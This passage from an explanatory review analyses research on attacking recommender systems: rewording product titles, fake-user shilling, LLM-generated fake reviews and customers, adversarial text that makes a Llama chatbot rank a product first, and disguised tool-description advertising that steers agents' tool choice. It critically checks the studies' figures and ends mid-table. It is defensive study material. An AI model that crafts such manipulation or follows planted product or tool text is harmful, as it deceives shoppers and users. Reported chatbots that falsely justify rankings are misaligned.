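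Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as stealthy, partly because the recommender's accuracy barely changed. Their measure was NDCG@10, which checks where the recommender ranks the item that a user really chose next. If that item is in place r of the top ten, the user contributes

1 / log₂(r + 1),

and otherwise 0. First place earns 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. NDCG@10 is the average over all users.

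The Sports score stayed at 0.0078 under TextFooler. At that score, the right item reached the top ten for at most 2.7% of users, even if it always came tenth. The unchanged score is good evidence that an operator who watched only accuracy would miss the attack. But it is weak evidence of what the other 97% of users saw, because their lists could fill up with promoted products without changing the score.

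### Does praise or polished copy help?

Zhang and colleagues write that even simple word insertion can increase exposure to some extent, but their results for Recformer don't support this. Adding praise changed exposure by −14.4% on Sports, −15.2% on Beauty and 0.0% on Toys. It also lowered exposure on all three datasets after fine-tuning. For P5 and TALLRec, it raised the average predicted probability in two of six tests, by 3.3% and 0.6%. (The published table for CoLLM repeats the figures for P5, so it can't settle the matter.)

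The likely reason is that Recformer measures how well a title matches the titles in a user's history. A word such as "fantastic" may attract a shopper, but it doesn't indicate whether the product is a yoga mat or a fishing rod, and it reduces the influence of the words that do.

ChatGPT's rewrites did better, with gains of 3.9% on Sports, 27.2% on Beauty and 24.7% on Toys. But after fine-tuning, the same rewrites gained only 0.8% on Sports and lost 17.7% on Beauty and 8.6% on Toys. So a seller who just asks for a catchier title can't count on a higher place. The large gains came from testing many versions against the recommender and keeping the ones that worked.

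### Why fake users achieve less against a model that reads titles

Zhang and colleagues also tested four shilling attacks, which add fake users to the training data, on the fine-tuned Recformer:

| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289% | 0.449% | 0.422% |
| Best of four fake-user attacks | 0.299% | 0.430% | 0.434% |
| TextFooler | 1.074% | 1.886% | 1.725% |

On the Beauty dataset, even the best fake-user attack lowered exposure. On the Toys dataset, the best attack used 100 fake users. With 1,000 fake users, about 5% of the number of real users, exposure rose only to 0.481%, and NDCG@10 was 7% lower than without an attack.

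In a recommender that identifies items only by number, 50 fake buyers can largely determine the embedding of an item with five real buyers. Recformer instead computes an item's representation from the words in its title, so there is no separate item embedding for fake buyers to corrupt. It learned what those words mean from a large amount of other text, which limits how much fake purchases of one brand of yoga socks can change the representation of those socks.

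CoLLM also uses item numbers, and one shilling attack on it raised the average predicted probability for toys from 0.38 to 0.50. The same attack lowered it for sports products, so these results support the explanation only weakly. The comparison may also understate the effect of fake users. There were about 1,200 target toys and only 100 fake users, so most targets can't have received many fake ratings unless each fake user rated many of them.

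### Rewriting a whole description

Sellers usually have more room in a product description than in a title. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a language model to write descriptions that recommenders rank highly. In the first phase, they fine-tuned a small model on all the product descriptions in a dataset, so that it learned the usual style. In the second, they added a penalty for every user u and target item i:

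max(highest score u gives any item − score of i for u + margin, 0).

If a user's highest predicted rating is 4.80 and the target item's is 4.30 (both invented for illustration), the margin of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.51. The penalty falls to 0 once the target leads by the margin, so, like the hinge loss in Seq2Sick, it stops the attack from wasting effort on users for whom it has already succeeded.

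This training needs the recommender's gradients. An attacker who lacks them trains a surrogate model on the scores the real system returns to fake profiles. The surrogate requires up to 5,000 fake profiles with 50 interactions or queries each, although Oh and colleagues argue that rewriting is more practical than injecting fake users.

The other variant uses a larger model, Llama 2, without changing its parameters. The prompt contains a few descriptions written by the fine-tuned model, and Llama 2 imitates them. The prompt can't mention the attack's purpose, because the model would probably refuse. Its descriptions are more fluent, but this variant depends on the first one for its examples.

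The table gives the average place of the target books in four recommenders, where a lower number is better.

| Description | HybridMF | AMR | UniSRec | FDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 542.5 | 549.0 | 552.1 | 550.4 |
| GPT-4 rewrite without examples | 579.4 | 542.6 | 522.8 | 549.7 |
| Llama 2 with examples | 536.1 | 526.1 | 433.0 | 534.9 |
| Fine-tuned model, using a surrogate | 385.0 | 529.2 | 456.5 | 540.1 |
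| Fine-tuned model, with full access | 366.0 | 497.1 | 394.8 | 514.7 |

When the attacker had full access, fine-tuning worked best on all four recommenders. When the attacker had only a surrogate, Llama 2 with examples did better than fine-tuning on three of the four, although the paper describes fine-tuning as the stronger method in that setting too.

FDSA's rankings changed least, probably because it relies heavily on item IDs. AMR was trained with small changes to the text features, which may have made it more resistant. The attack raised the targets' average rank in AMR by about 50 places, but their share of top-20 places fell slightly, from 9.1% to 9.0%. The average can improve without more users seeing a book, for example when it moves from 600th place to 500th.

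The largest effect was on HybridMF, where the targets' share of top-20 places rose from 11% to 56%. This probably overstates what a seller could achieve, because the test seems to have ranked the targets against only about 1,000 other books. About 100 of the 10,000 books were targets, so in a full ranking they should have started with about 1% of the places, but they started with about 10%. Their average place, near 550, also suggests a shorter list.

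A plain rewrite by GPT-4 improved the target items' average rank in five of the six tests across books, electronics and films, usually by a small amount. Llama 2, given no examples, improved it in three. Training the model to raise an item's rank helped most. On HybridMF, the first training phase alone left the average rank at 550.5, although it raised the target items' share of top-20 places to 23%. The second phase alone improved the average rank to 398.0.

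### When an item starts with almost no exposure

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. They tested MoRec and UniSRec, two recommenders that don't use item numbers, on Amazon beauty products that had almost no chance of being recommended. TextFooler and a similar attack never got a target product into the top 50 recommendations for more than 0.1% of users. Adding fake users worked better, but only when they made up more than 0.1% of all users, or more than 100,000 accounts on a platform with 100 million customers.

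The starting point explains part of the disagreement. In the earlier study, the average beauty product already had an exposure of 0.46%, so many items must have been close enough to the cutoff for a small boost to help. But TextFooler also raised the exposure of the 150 least popular beauty products by 1.5 percentage points, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation. The systems also differ. Recformer compares the title's embedding with the user's history directly, while MoRec and UniSRec process the text embedding further, and Wang and colleagues think this step smooths out small changes in wording.

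The TextSimu paper points out that a seller doesn't need to keep changes small, because sellers are allowed to replace a product's whole description, whereas a spammer's message has to look innocent. The TextSimu attack makes the target's text resemble that of popular items. It finds the 50 popular items with the most similar text, builds a network linking words that appear next to each other, and picks out the most central words. Several copies of a language model, each with a different persona, then write descriptions containing these words and revise them together, with limited feedback from the recommender.

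In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewording attacks distort the meaning of the original text and that platforms could easily detect them. They gave their own attacker less information. It sees a fifth of the interactions and can send a limited number of queries, but doesn't know the recommender's prompt or model.

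A language model first generates candidates for the hidden prompt from examples of users' histories and the items they chose next. It combines and varies the best candidates, keeping the most accurate one, until they stop improving. The attacker uses the final prompt to train a small surrogate model. Next, a language model rewrites the target item's title in the style of popular and frequently recommended items. Finally, the attacker creates fake users, numbering 2% of the real ones, whose histories place the target among popular products.

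The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset. On Beauty, the share of users with a target in their top ten rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. The next table shows the top 50.

| Attack | Beauty | Goodreads (books) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0317% | 0% | 0.0843% |
| TextFooler, title only | 0.0159% | 0.0587% | 0.1055% |
| PuncAttack, title only | 0.0238% | 0.0657% | 0.1265% |
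| New title and fake users | 0.0927% | 0.0657% | 0.1635% |

The nearly fourfold improvement on Beauty that Zhao and colleagues emphasize starts from almost zero. If the percentages are shares of the 40,226 users, the attack put a target in the top ten for about 12 more users and in the top 50 for about 24 more. This took about 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, the full attack reached about four users, no more than punctuation alone did.

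On the Beauty dataset, changing only the title with TextFooler or PuncAttack lowered the top-50 figure. Zhao and colleagues trained the recommender on the altered titles, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed titles after training. A model trained on an odd title may treat it as ordinary, which could be another reason small edits achieved less in Zhao's study.

Together, these studies suggest that rewording helps a seller most when the item already has some exposure and the system computes its scores directly from text. The evidence that rewording can get an obscure product recommended is much weaker.

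### Making one user's recommendations worse

An attacker can also tamper with the user's side of the input. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CheatAgent*, describe an untargeted attack that inserts words into the prompt template or items into the user's history. If Y is the item that the user really chose next, X the original input and X̂ the altered one, the attack looks for the X̂ that maximizes

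−log P(Y | X̂), with at most Δ changes to X.

Lowering the probability of the right item from 0.20 to 0.05 raises this loss from 1.6 to 3.0. The attacker hides each word or item in turn and measures how much the loss rises to decide where to make insertions. A language model then suggests insertions next to the positions where the loss rose most. The attacker keeps that model fixed and trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before its instructions, using the recommender's output probabilities as feedback.

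A seller normally couldn't carry out this attack, because the operator writes the template and the user creates the history. Zhao and colleagues criticize it for assuming access to the prompt. The attacker would have to intercept requests or break into the system, and could then probably do more direct damage.

Adding items to a user's history can change which recommendation is right, just as changing a word in a sentence can change its correct translation. If someone adds three fishing rods to a cyclist's history, a good recommender should suggest more fishing gear. This would count as a successful attack, because the original choice is still treated as the right answer. Inserting a meaningless word into the template is a cleaner test, since it gives the recommender no reason to change the list.

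### When is a higher rank illegitimate?

A bilingual reader can usually tell whether a translation is wrong, but there is no correct list of recommendations to compare a recommender's output with. Sellers write titles partly to attract customers, and a title that describes a product more clearly may deserve a higher rank. A rise in rank therefore doesn't show by itself that anyone has attacked the system.

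One possible rule is that rewording must not change the facts stated about the product. TextFooler broke this rule when it changed a toy tablet into a toy "table", which raised exposure from 0.8% to 7.7%. But it followed the rule when it replaced "Nutrition" with "Nourishment" in the name of a hair conditioner, and exposure still rose from 3.2% to 14.4%. The rule can also forbid honest improvements, such as adding that a pencil is waterproof when the original title omits it, which helps shoppers who want a waterproof pencil.

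The rule is also hard to check from text alone. Zhao and colleagues show a rewritten title for an eyebrow pencil that adds the claim "long-wearing" and a weight of 0.04 ounces. Neither is in the original title, and the rewriting prompt calls for more attractive attributes, so only someone with the product information could tell whether the additions are true or invented.

People can also judge how realistic the text is. Oh and colleagues had five people each compare 20 sets of descriptions. Each set contained the original, a version by the fine-tuned attack model and a version by GPT-2, an older language model. When asked which was more realistic, they chose the attack's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If each comparison produced one choice and the other 59 went to the originals, people chose the original almost twice as often as the attack's version. The result shows that the attack's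 text is more realistic than GPT-2's, which is a low standard.

A realistic description can also be false. Oh and colleagues admit that some of their rewrites contain invented facts, such as a book description that treated the author as the main character. They consider this less relevant for an attack, because the attacker only wants a higher rank, but it matters a great deal when judging whether the item deserves that rank.

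Researchers most often judge reworded titles by their similarity to the originals, but this measure is misleading in the clearest cases. TextFooler's titles had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the dataset. ChatGPT's rewrites, which are closest to what an honest seller might do, scored 0.79 to 0.82. PuncAttack's titles, which contain stray punctuation, scored 0.86 to 0.88, so a platform that used similarity to detect manipulation would be more likely to flag ChatGPT's polished titles than PuncAttack's.

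The scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. TextFooler's filter required an angular similarity of at least 0.84, or a cosine similarity of about 0.88 on the usual definition, yet the finished titles averaged well below that. The filter and the final evaluation may have used different encoders. Zhao and colleagues required at least 70% of the words in the old and new versions of a beauty title to appear in both. In their eyebrow pencil example, only 5 of 11 words (45%) do. Their method allows this because it uses the best title it has found if none meets the requirements.

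A more useful test is whether the recommender gives a product about the same exposure under two truthful titles that tell a shopper the same thing. The conditioner's exposure can't rightly be both 3.2% and 14.4%, so the model has made an error with at least one of the titles, though the test doesn't show which. The exposure under the original title may have been too low, in which case the seller's edit corrected a mistake.

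If an altered title were simply better written, it should help in more than one recommender. Titles that Zhang and colleagues optimized for TALLRec also helped on CoLLM, and vice versa, but both systems use the same underlying language model. Altered titles transferred between Recformer and either of these systems did worse than the originals in all 12 comparisons. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from peculiarities of one model.

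Such peculiarities can harm sellers even when nobody is attacking. In their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that recommenders based on language models favor text written by AI, and that this bias grows as the system learns from its own recommendations. A seller who uses a chatbot to tidy up a description could therefore gain an unintended advantage over one who writes without AI. Wang and colleagues also describe a bias toward items whose names contain many easily predicted words.

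A platform could test whether a new title deserves its higher rank by showing randomly chosen shoppers either the old or the new version in the same position on the page. If more shoppers bought and kept the product under the new title, it would be reasonable to rank it higher. Zhang, Oh and Zhao and their colleagues worked with records of past behavior, which can't show how shoppers would have responded to a title they never saw.

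## How do fake users and false reviews change recommendations?

If rewording an item's text doesn't raise it far enough in the rankings, a seller can try to change what the recommender learns by registering fake users who rate the item highly. These attacks, called shilling attacks, did little to Recformer, which works from titles and has no separate embedding for each item. But many recommenders predict what people will like from the ratings of others with similar tastes, and fake users can pose as people with those tastes.

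### How two fake users reach a real one

In this invented example, a recommender predicts how Ann and Dan would rate a target film. It measures the distance between two people by adding up the differences between their ratings of the other two films. It then averages the three closest people's ratings of the target film.

| User | Popular film | Second film | Target film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 | ? |
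| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Eve | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Finn | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fake user 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake user 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Without the fake users, the people closest to Ann are Ben, Cara and Eve, at distances of 1, 2 and 4. Her predicted rating is (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2.0. The fake users are at distances of 0 and 1, so they displace Cara and Eve and raise the prediction to (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4.0. Dan dislikes the popular film, so the fake users are farther from him than Eve, Finn and Ben, and his prediction stays at 2.3.

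In a bandwagon attack, the attacker doesn't need to see Ann's ratings, because a fake user who praises a popular film will resemble many of its fans. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides the items in a fake profile into four parts. Selected items, such as the popular film, connect the fake user to real ones. Filler items make the profile look normal, the target item gets the rating the attacker wants, and the rest stay unrated.

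In a random attack, fake users rate items chosen at random. On a site with 10,000 films, a fake user who rates 30 this way will share an average of only 30 × 30 / 10,000 = 0.09 films with a real user who has rated 30, so the recommender will usually have no shared ratings to compare.

Recommenders that learn embeddings are vulnerable to a similar attack. Fake users who rate the popular film highly get embeddings close to those of its real fans. They also give the target five stars, and to fit those ratings, training moves the target's embedding toward theirs. This also raises the target's score for the real fans.

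### Profiles learned from real users

Simple fake profiles take little effort to make but are easy to detect, because their ratings are often extreme and inconsistent with how people rate related items. Wu and colleagues designed an attack called GOAT to produce more natural profiles. It uses a real user as a template, copies some of the items that user rated, and, if it needs more, adds items that people have rated alongside them. This keeps profiles short, which matters because many platforms require users to buy an item before rating it.

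GOAT then generates the ratings with two competing neural networks. One proposes ratings for the chosen items, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network also blends each rating with those of related items, so that a fake user is less likely to rate one film highly and a very similar one poorly. Finally, the attacker adds a high rating for the target. GOAT needs some users' histories but no access to the recommender's parameters.

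Some recommenders also use side features such as a user's age, gender and occupation, so a fake user needs a believable combination of features and ratings. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) copy the features from real users and train a network to generate ratings that fit those features. They tested the attack on a dataset of 943 people and 1,682 films, adding 50 fake users with at most 36 ratings each.

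The share of real users with one target film in their top five rose from zero to 61%. An older attack, adapted to use side features, reached 30%. However, this film gave the best result of five randomly chosen targets. The recommender under attack also calculates each film's representation from all its ratings, so a fake rating directly affects the film's score for everyone.

The attack was much less reliable on other systems. In a second recommender, which combines ratings and side features before comparing users with films, the best result for another target was 13%. In a variant that gives side features a more direct influence on the prediction, it was 0.5%. The attack failed when Wang and Du tried it on recommenders that use only ratings.

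Wang and Du's evidence that the fake users are hard to detect is also weaker than it looks. They used a detector that gives each user a suspicion score, and measured the chance that a random fake user scores higher than a random real one. Random guessing would get 0.5. For the most successful attack the figure was 0.26, which means that fake users usually looked more ordinary than real ones. Wang and Du interpret this as a sign of stealth, but a platform could reverse the scores, treating the most ordinary users as the most suspicious, and get 0.74. That is higher than the 0.61 the original detector got against a version of the older attack.

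### Training a program to write the most effective review

Attackers can also use fake reviews to manipulate recommenders that base their predictions on review text. In *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation*, Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) add one fake review to an item and measure the prediction shift, which is the average change in the item's predicted rating among users who haven't rated it. The recommenders they attacked use an item's current reviews for every prediction, so the fake review takes effect without retraining. The paper calls this shilling, but it is a test-time attack rather than poisoning.

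The researchers first trained a language model to write a missing review of an item from its other reviews. This taught it to write plausible reviews but not effective ones. No one could supply examples of the most effective review, so they continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward

R = prediction shift + 1 / perplexity + relevance.

The second term rewards fluent text, and the third rewards words that also appear in the item's genuine reviews. At each step, the program writes one review by sampling words and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training makes the sampled review's words more likely if it earns a higher reward than the other review, and less likely if it earns a lower one. The program needs the recommender's predicted ratings but not its parameters. A separate training objective encourages the program to mention specific properties, such as sturdiness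 or price.

The table shows how these objectives affected reviews of musical instruments. The victim was DeepCoNN, a recommender that bases its predictions entirely on reviews.

| Training objective | Prediction shift (stars) | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 0.670 | 150.3 | 0.081 |
| Shift and fluency | 0.619 | 6.9 | 0.198 |
| Shift, fluency and relevance | 0.391 | 8.3 | 0.253 |
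| All three, plus specific properties | 0.363 | 7.0 | 0.262 |

With only the shift as its reward, the program produced strings of praise words that were obviously not reviews. In the second version, which also rewarded fluency, the shift fell by only 0.05 and the perplexity became about the same as that of genuine reviews (6.9). Adding relevance to the reward in the third version reduced the shift much more. The published averages add up to a total reward of about 0.96 for the second version and 0.76 for the third, so training on the full reward doesn't seem to have found the best balance, even as measured by that reward.

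Chiang and colleagues tested the complete method on three categories of Amazon products and on Yelp, with 500 items for each evaluation. The other two victims, NRCMA and RMG, combine reviews with embeddings for individual users and items. These are the ranges of the prediction shift across the four datasets:

| Added review | DeepCoNN | NRCMA | RMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a genuine five-star review | 0.012–0.029 | 0.021–0.033 | 0.008–0.023 |
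| Copy with words replaced to raise the rating | 0.019–0.035 | 0.037–0.055 | 0.020–0.078 |
| Generated review | 0.228–0.431 | 0.052–0.087 | 0.037–0.192 |

A genuine five-star review barely changed the predictions, so most of the effect came from wording that the recommenders overvalued, not from the favorable opinion. NRCMA and RMG were probably more resistant because a new review doesn't change their embeddings until the operator retrains the system.

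The study didn't measure positions in a list, so it doesn't show how many more people would see the item. The attacker also needs many predicted ratings during training, which a real platform would be unlikely to provide.

### Could people or software spot the generated reviews?

Chiang and colleagues asked 53 people from a university to rate reviews from 1 to 5. The generated reviews scored 4.03 for fluency and 3.98 for informativeness, compared with 4.00 and 3.47 for genuine ones. This is good evidence that the generated reviews read well, but it doesn't show that people would take them for genuine, because the researchers didn't ask participants to identify fakes.

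The researchers also tested the reviews with a detector built to recognize text from GPT-2. It classified 68.6% of genuine reviews as human-written, compared with 45% of the reviews generated to attack NRCMA, 42% for RMG and 16.8% for DeepCoNN, the system on which the attack worked best. A platform that deleted every review the detector classified as machine-written would remove 83% of the reviews aimed at DeepCoNN, but also 31% of the genuine ones.

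### Language models that invent the whole customer

A review looks more suspicious if its author has no other history, and newer attacks therefore generate ratings and reviews together. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, describe an attack called RAGAN. One part learns patterns of ratings from whatever data the attacker can collect, and a general-purpose AI model writes matching reviews, using real ones as examples. A surrogate recommender estimates how well the profiles promote the target, and a detector estimates how easily they can be recognized. The attack improves the profiles by minimizing

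λ · (promotion loss) + (1 − λ) · (detection loss),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of promotion relative to concealment. Yang and colleagues report that RAGAN outperformed earlier attacks on both counts.

AgentSA needs less data about real users. In *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with the target's title and category and have a language model invent a customer who would want it, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. The model then checks whether this customer would like the target and starts again if not. AgentSA selects a varied group from a larger pool of candidates, because nearly identical customers would be easy to spot.

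Each fake customer chooses items, rates them and writes reviews. Before each decision, the model looks up the customer's most recent actions and its actions on the most similar items, which helps keep the behavior consistent. Reviews of other products also promote the target indirectly. If the target is a large screen, a review of another electronic product might emphasize immersion, a quality the two share. A recommender that uses review text may then treat the products as more similar and show the screen to people who bought the other one.

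Gu and colleagues report that AgentSA was more effective and harder to detect than earlier attacks that need little inside knowledge, both on recommenders that use only ratings and those that also use reviews. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) is an earlier version of the same work, in which the attack is named Agent4SR, so it isn't independent confirmation.

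### What happened with real fraudulent reviews?

In these experiments, researchers designed the fake users or reviews themselves and tested them on simulated recommenders. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, instead studied suspected fraud already in Amazon and Yelp data. They trained a standard ratings-only recommender once with the suspected spammers and once without them, then compared its predictions for everyone else. The ratings per user in this table are calculated from the published totals.

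| Dataset | Ratings per user | Suspected spammers | Prediction shift (stars) | Other users with worse recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | 1.5 | 3.3% | 0.122 | 0.7% |
| Amazon health | 1.4 | 4.1% | 0.047 | 5.6% |
| Yelp hotels | 1.2 | 14.9% | 0.150 | 4.0% |
| Yelp restaurants | 1.9 | 20.3% | 0.133 | 26.6% |

Earlier simulations found shifts of 0.5 to 1.5 stars. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the real shifts were too small to promote or demote the products that spammers attacked. Average prediction error hardly changed in three datasets, and for beauty products it was slightly lower with the spammers included. But more than a quarter of the restaurant users got worse recommendations, which the average error did not show.

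Part of the contrast with simulations may come from the study's design. Simulations usually measure the shift in the target item's predicted rating. If Shrestha and colleagues averaged over all predictions, which is unclear from the paper, a change of one star in 10% of them would average out to only 0.1 stars. Real spammers may also have been trying to persuade human readers rather than influence a recommender, and some were probably working against each other.

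Shilling also has little chance of working on these datasets. A fake user links a popular item to a target by rating both, but the average user here rated fewer than two items. Shilling might therefore have a larger effect on a platform whose users rate more items.

The study may also have misidentified spammers. For Yelp, the researchers counted anyone with at least one review caught by the company's own filter. For Amazon, they counted anyone who had given four or five stars in a review that few readers found helpful, which could include honest reviewers. Undetected spammers remained in both versions of the data. The study didn't remove an equal number of ordinary users for comparison, so some of the shift may come from training on less data. The small shifts in this two-page preliminary analysis are a reason to doubt the size of simulated effects, but they aren't a reliable estimate of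 the damage on large platforms.

There is also some second-hand evidence of attacks outside simulations. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that researchers had successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp in experiments, and that companies including Amazon, Sony and eBay had been victims of shilling. These reports suggest that the threat is real, but they don't show how far a typical attack moves a product in recommendations.

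### Why a false opinion is harder to check than a false label

A careful reader can catch a mislabeled review or, with more effort, a planted translation. A fake five-star rating for a dull film is harder to catch because some people love dull films, so there is no correct rating to compare it with. Adding a review written by a language model to explain the rating makes the false opinion even more plausible.

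Comparing each user's ratings with the majority's doesn't reliably identify spammers. Shrestha and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings matched what most genuine users thought of the same products, and found similar distributions for spammers and everyone else. A platform that removed everyone with unusual opinions would lose honest customers and keep the spammers who had rated most products conventionally.

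In a text classifier, a mislabeled review mainly affects texts with similar wording. In a recommender based on ratings, the similarity between people depends on their ratings, so an attacker can choose whom a fake user will resemble. The two fake users in the invented example changed Ann's predicted rating but not Dan's. A third fake user who gave the popular film one star, the second film four and the target five would match Dan exactly and raise his predicted rating from 2.3 to 3.3.

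## What changes when a chatbot or agent makes the recommendation?

Recommenders such as Recformer and TALLRec score each item separately. A shopping chatbot instead receives the shopper's request and the texts of several products in one prompt, then writes a ranked list with a few words about each product. In their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues name Amazon's Rufus as an example already in use.

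The chatbot writes its list one token at a time, so it chooses the top product much as a translation model chooses a word. In an invented example, the list starts with product A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. C's seller then adds text that raises the logit for C by 2. This multiplies C's probability by e², or about 7.4, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The results are 0.22 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.65 for C, so A and B each lose more than half of their probability although their descriptions haven't changed. C's seller can also try to lower the rivals' logits directly, because the model processes all three texts together.

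The output is both a ranking and a piece of generated text, and an attack can make either of them wrong.

### Making the answer begin with one product

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, attacked a Llama 2 chatbot that recommended coffee machines from a catalog of ten fictitious products. The prompt contained details such as each machine's description, price and customer rating, followed by a request for an affordable one. The attacker could add text to one machine's entry and had access to the model's gradients.

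The attack looks for text that makes the answer open with "1." and the name of the target product. It minimizes the cross-entropy of that opening,

L = −Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the opening).

Suppose the opening for a machine called ColdBrew Master has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.01, 0.95 and 0.98 (invented figures). The loss is 4.8, and nearly all of it comes from the second token, which determines the product named. If the added text raises that token's probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.7. The name comes almost at the start, unlike a keyword in the middle of a translation, so there is little output before it that an edit could change.

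The search begins with a row of placeholder tokens. At each step, it picks one and uses the gradient to find a replacement that should lower the loss. Other researchers developed this method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to get around the safety training of language models. It produces strings of unrelated word fragments that a person would notice immediately.

ColdBrew Master costs $199, and the model almost never recommended it to someone who wanted an affordable machine. After 100 steps of the search, it was the top recommendation. QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that usually came second, took about 1,000 steps to reach first place.

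In one published answer, the chatbot lists ColdBrew Master first, calls it "relatively inexpensive", and omits a $29 machine from the same catalog. The attack had optimized only the opening of the answer, but the model then wrote a false justification for the ranking. A shopper who sees only the answer can't compare it with the prices the chatbot left out.

In these tests, the products were always in the same order in the prompt, which a seller couldn't count on. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products in 200 further tests, the added text improved ColdBrew Master's rank in about 40% of them and made no difference in most of the others. For QuickBrew Express, the text lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Kumar and Lakkaraju then repeated the search with a new random order at every step, so that the text had to work in many orders. This made the attack more reliable for both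 products.

### Adding readability to the objective

A shop could easily filter out strings of word fragments. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, describe a method called Rank Anything First, which tries to produce text that reads like part of the product description. It writes from left to right and chooses each token in two stages. The first uses gradients and the model's own next-word predictions to draw up a shortlist of 512 tokens. The second calculates an exact loss for each of them,

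40 · L_rank + w · L_read.

L_rank is the average cross-entropy of the target product's name in the answer. L_read is −log P(token | description and text added so far), which is low when the token is a natural continuation. The weight w changes from one position to the next:

w = 2 · (H_max − H) / H_max.

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which measures its uncertainty, and H_max is the highest possible value. w is 1.5 when H is a quarter of H_max and 0.5 when H is three quarters of it. The attack therefore keeps to normal usage where the next word is nearly certain and focuses on the ranking where many words would fit. It picks a token at random, favoring those with a low loss, and repeats both stages until the choice stops changing.

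Xing and colleagues tested the method on four small open models, with the products in random order and 30 added tokens. The table shows the target's average place (lower is better). The last column gives the range for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method across the three categories.

| Model | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.43 | 3.37 | 3.26 | 5.85–6.83 |
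| Mistral 7B | 4.20 | 2.54 | 2.79 | 5.59–5.85 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.33 | 3.82 | 2.36 | 6.09–6.52 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.13 | 4.03 | 3.57 | 6.04–6.91 |

The researchers assume that the average place would be 5.5 without an attack, but they didn't measure it. A version that optimized only readability is a better baseline. It averaged 5.81 on Llama, while the full method averaged 3.69, so the ranking objective improved the average by about two places. A version that optimized only the ranking averaged 5.01, worse than the full method, apparently because its search had trouble settling on a token.

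The older method scored worse than the middle rank of 5.5 in all 12 combinations. It may still have had some effect, since the model might have ranked the products even lower without the attack. The comparison would be unfair if Xing and colleagues didn't use the version that Kumar and Lakkaraju optimized on shuffled lists.

Text optimized on Llama to promote cameras worked almost as well on the other three small models, with average ranks between 3.32 and 3.92. On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model from November 2025, the average was 5.76. Xing and colleagues suggest that the method keeps part of its effect on such models, though they don't claim that it works reliably. The average of 5.76 is not evidence of a partial effect without a measurement of GPT-5.1's rankings before the attack.

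Readable text can also be false. In one example, the method added a false claim that a book had won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. It is reasonable for a model to rank the book higher based on that claim, but ranking it higher because of a string of word fragments is clearly an error.

### Tools that advertise to the model

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up the weather with an outside tool. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The model chooses among tools using their names and descriptions, so companies that charge for similar tools compete to be chosen, much as sellers compete for a place on a recommendation list.

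*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a provider could win this competition by changing only the tool's name or description. When the description began with a sentence calling the tool the best of all, the models chose it every time in almost all the tests. A person reviewing the tool would probably notice such a boast, so the researchers also had GPT-4o write disguised advertising in four styles: claiming expert approval, appealing to emotions, exaggerating, and using subtle suggestion. A genetic algorithm then altered and combined the descriptions over five rounds, keeping those that looked least suspicious.

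They tested the four styles on eight kinds of tool, with ten queries for each. Every test included five competing tools, so a random choice would pick the attacker's tool 17% of the time.

| Model | Chose the tool, average of four styles | Chose the tool, expert approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 95% |
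| GPT-4o | 22% | 23% |

The effect is large for four of the five models, but for GPT-4o it could be due to chance. In 23 of its 32 tests, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool in all ten queries or in none, so its 320 queries provide much less evidence than 320 independent queries would.

Wang and colleagues also asked several language models to flag suspicious descriptions. The models flagged at most 5% of the refined advertisements in any style, compared with 10% of the original, honest descriptions. A platform that relied on them would have rejected honest tools more often than manipulated ones.

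The study's estimate of the money at stake is unreliable. It puts the yearly revenue of one popular search tool at $310,250, but the figures in its formula multiply to $31,025. This error carries over into the claim that an attacker could gain about $248,000 a year at the expense of other search tools.

### When several sellers attack at once

A seller's gain from an attack depends on what rivals do. In this invented example, two sellers, A and B, offer equally good products through the same chatbot. Each cell shows A's daily sales, then B's.

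| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
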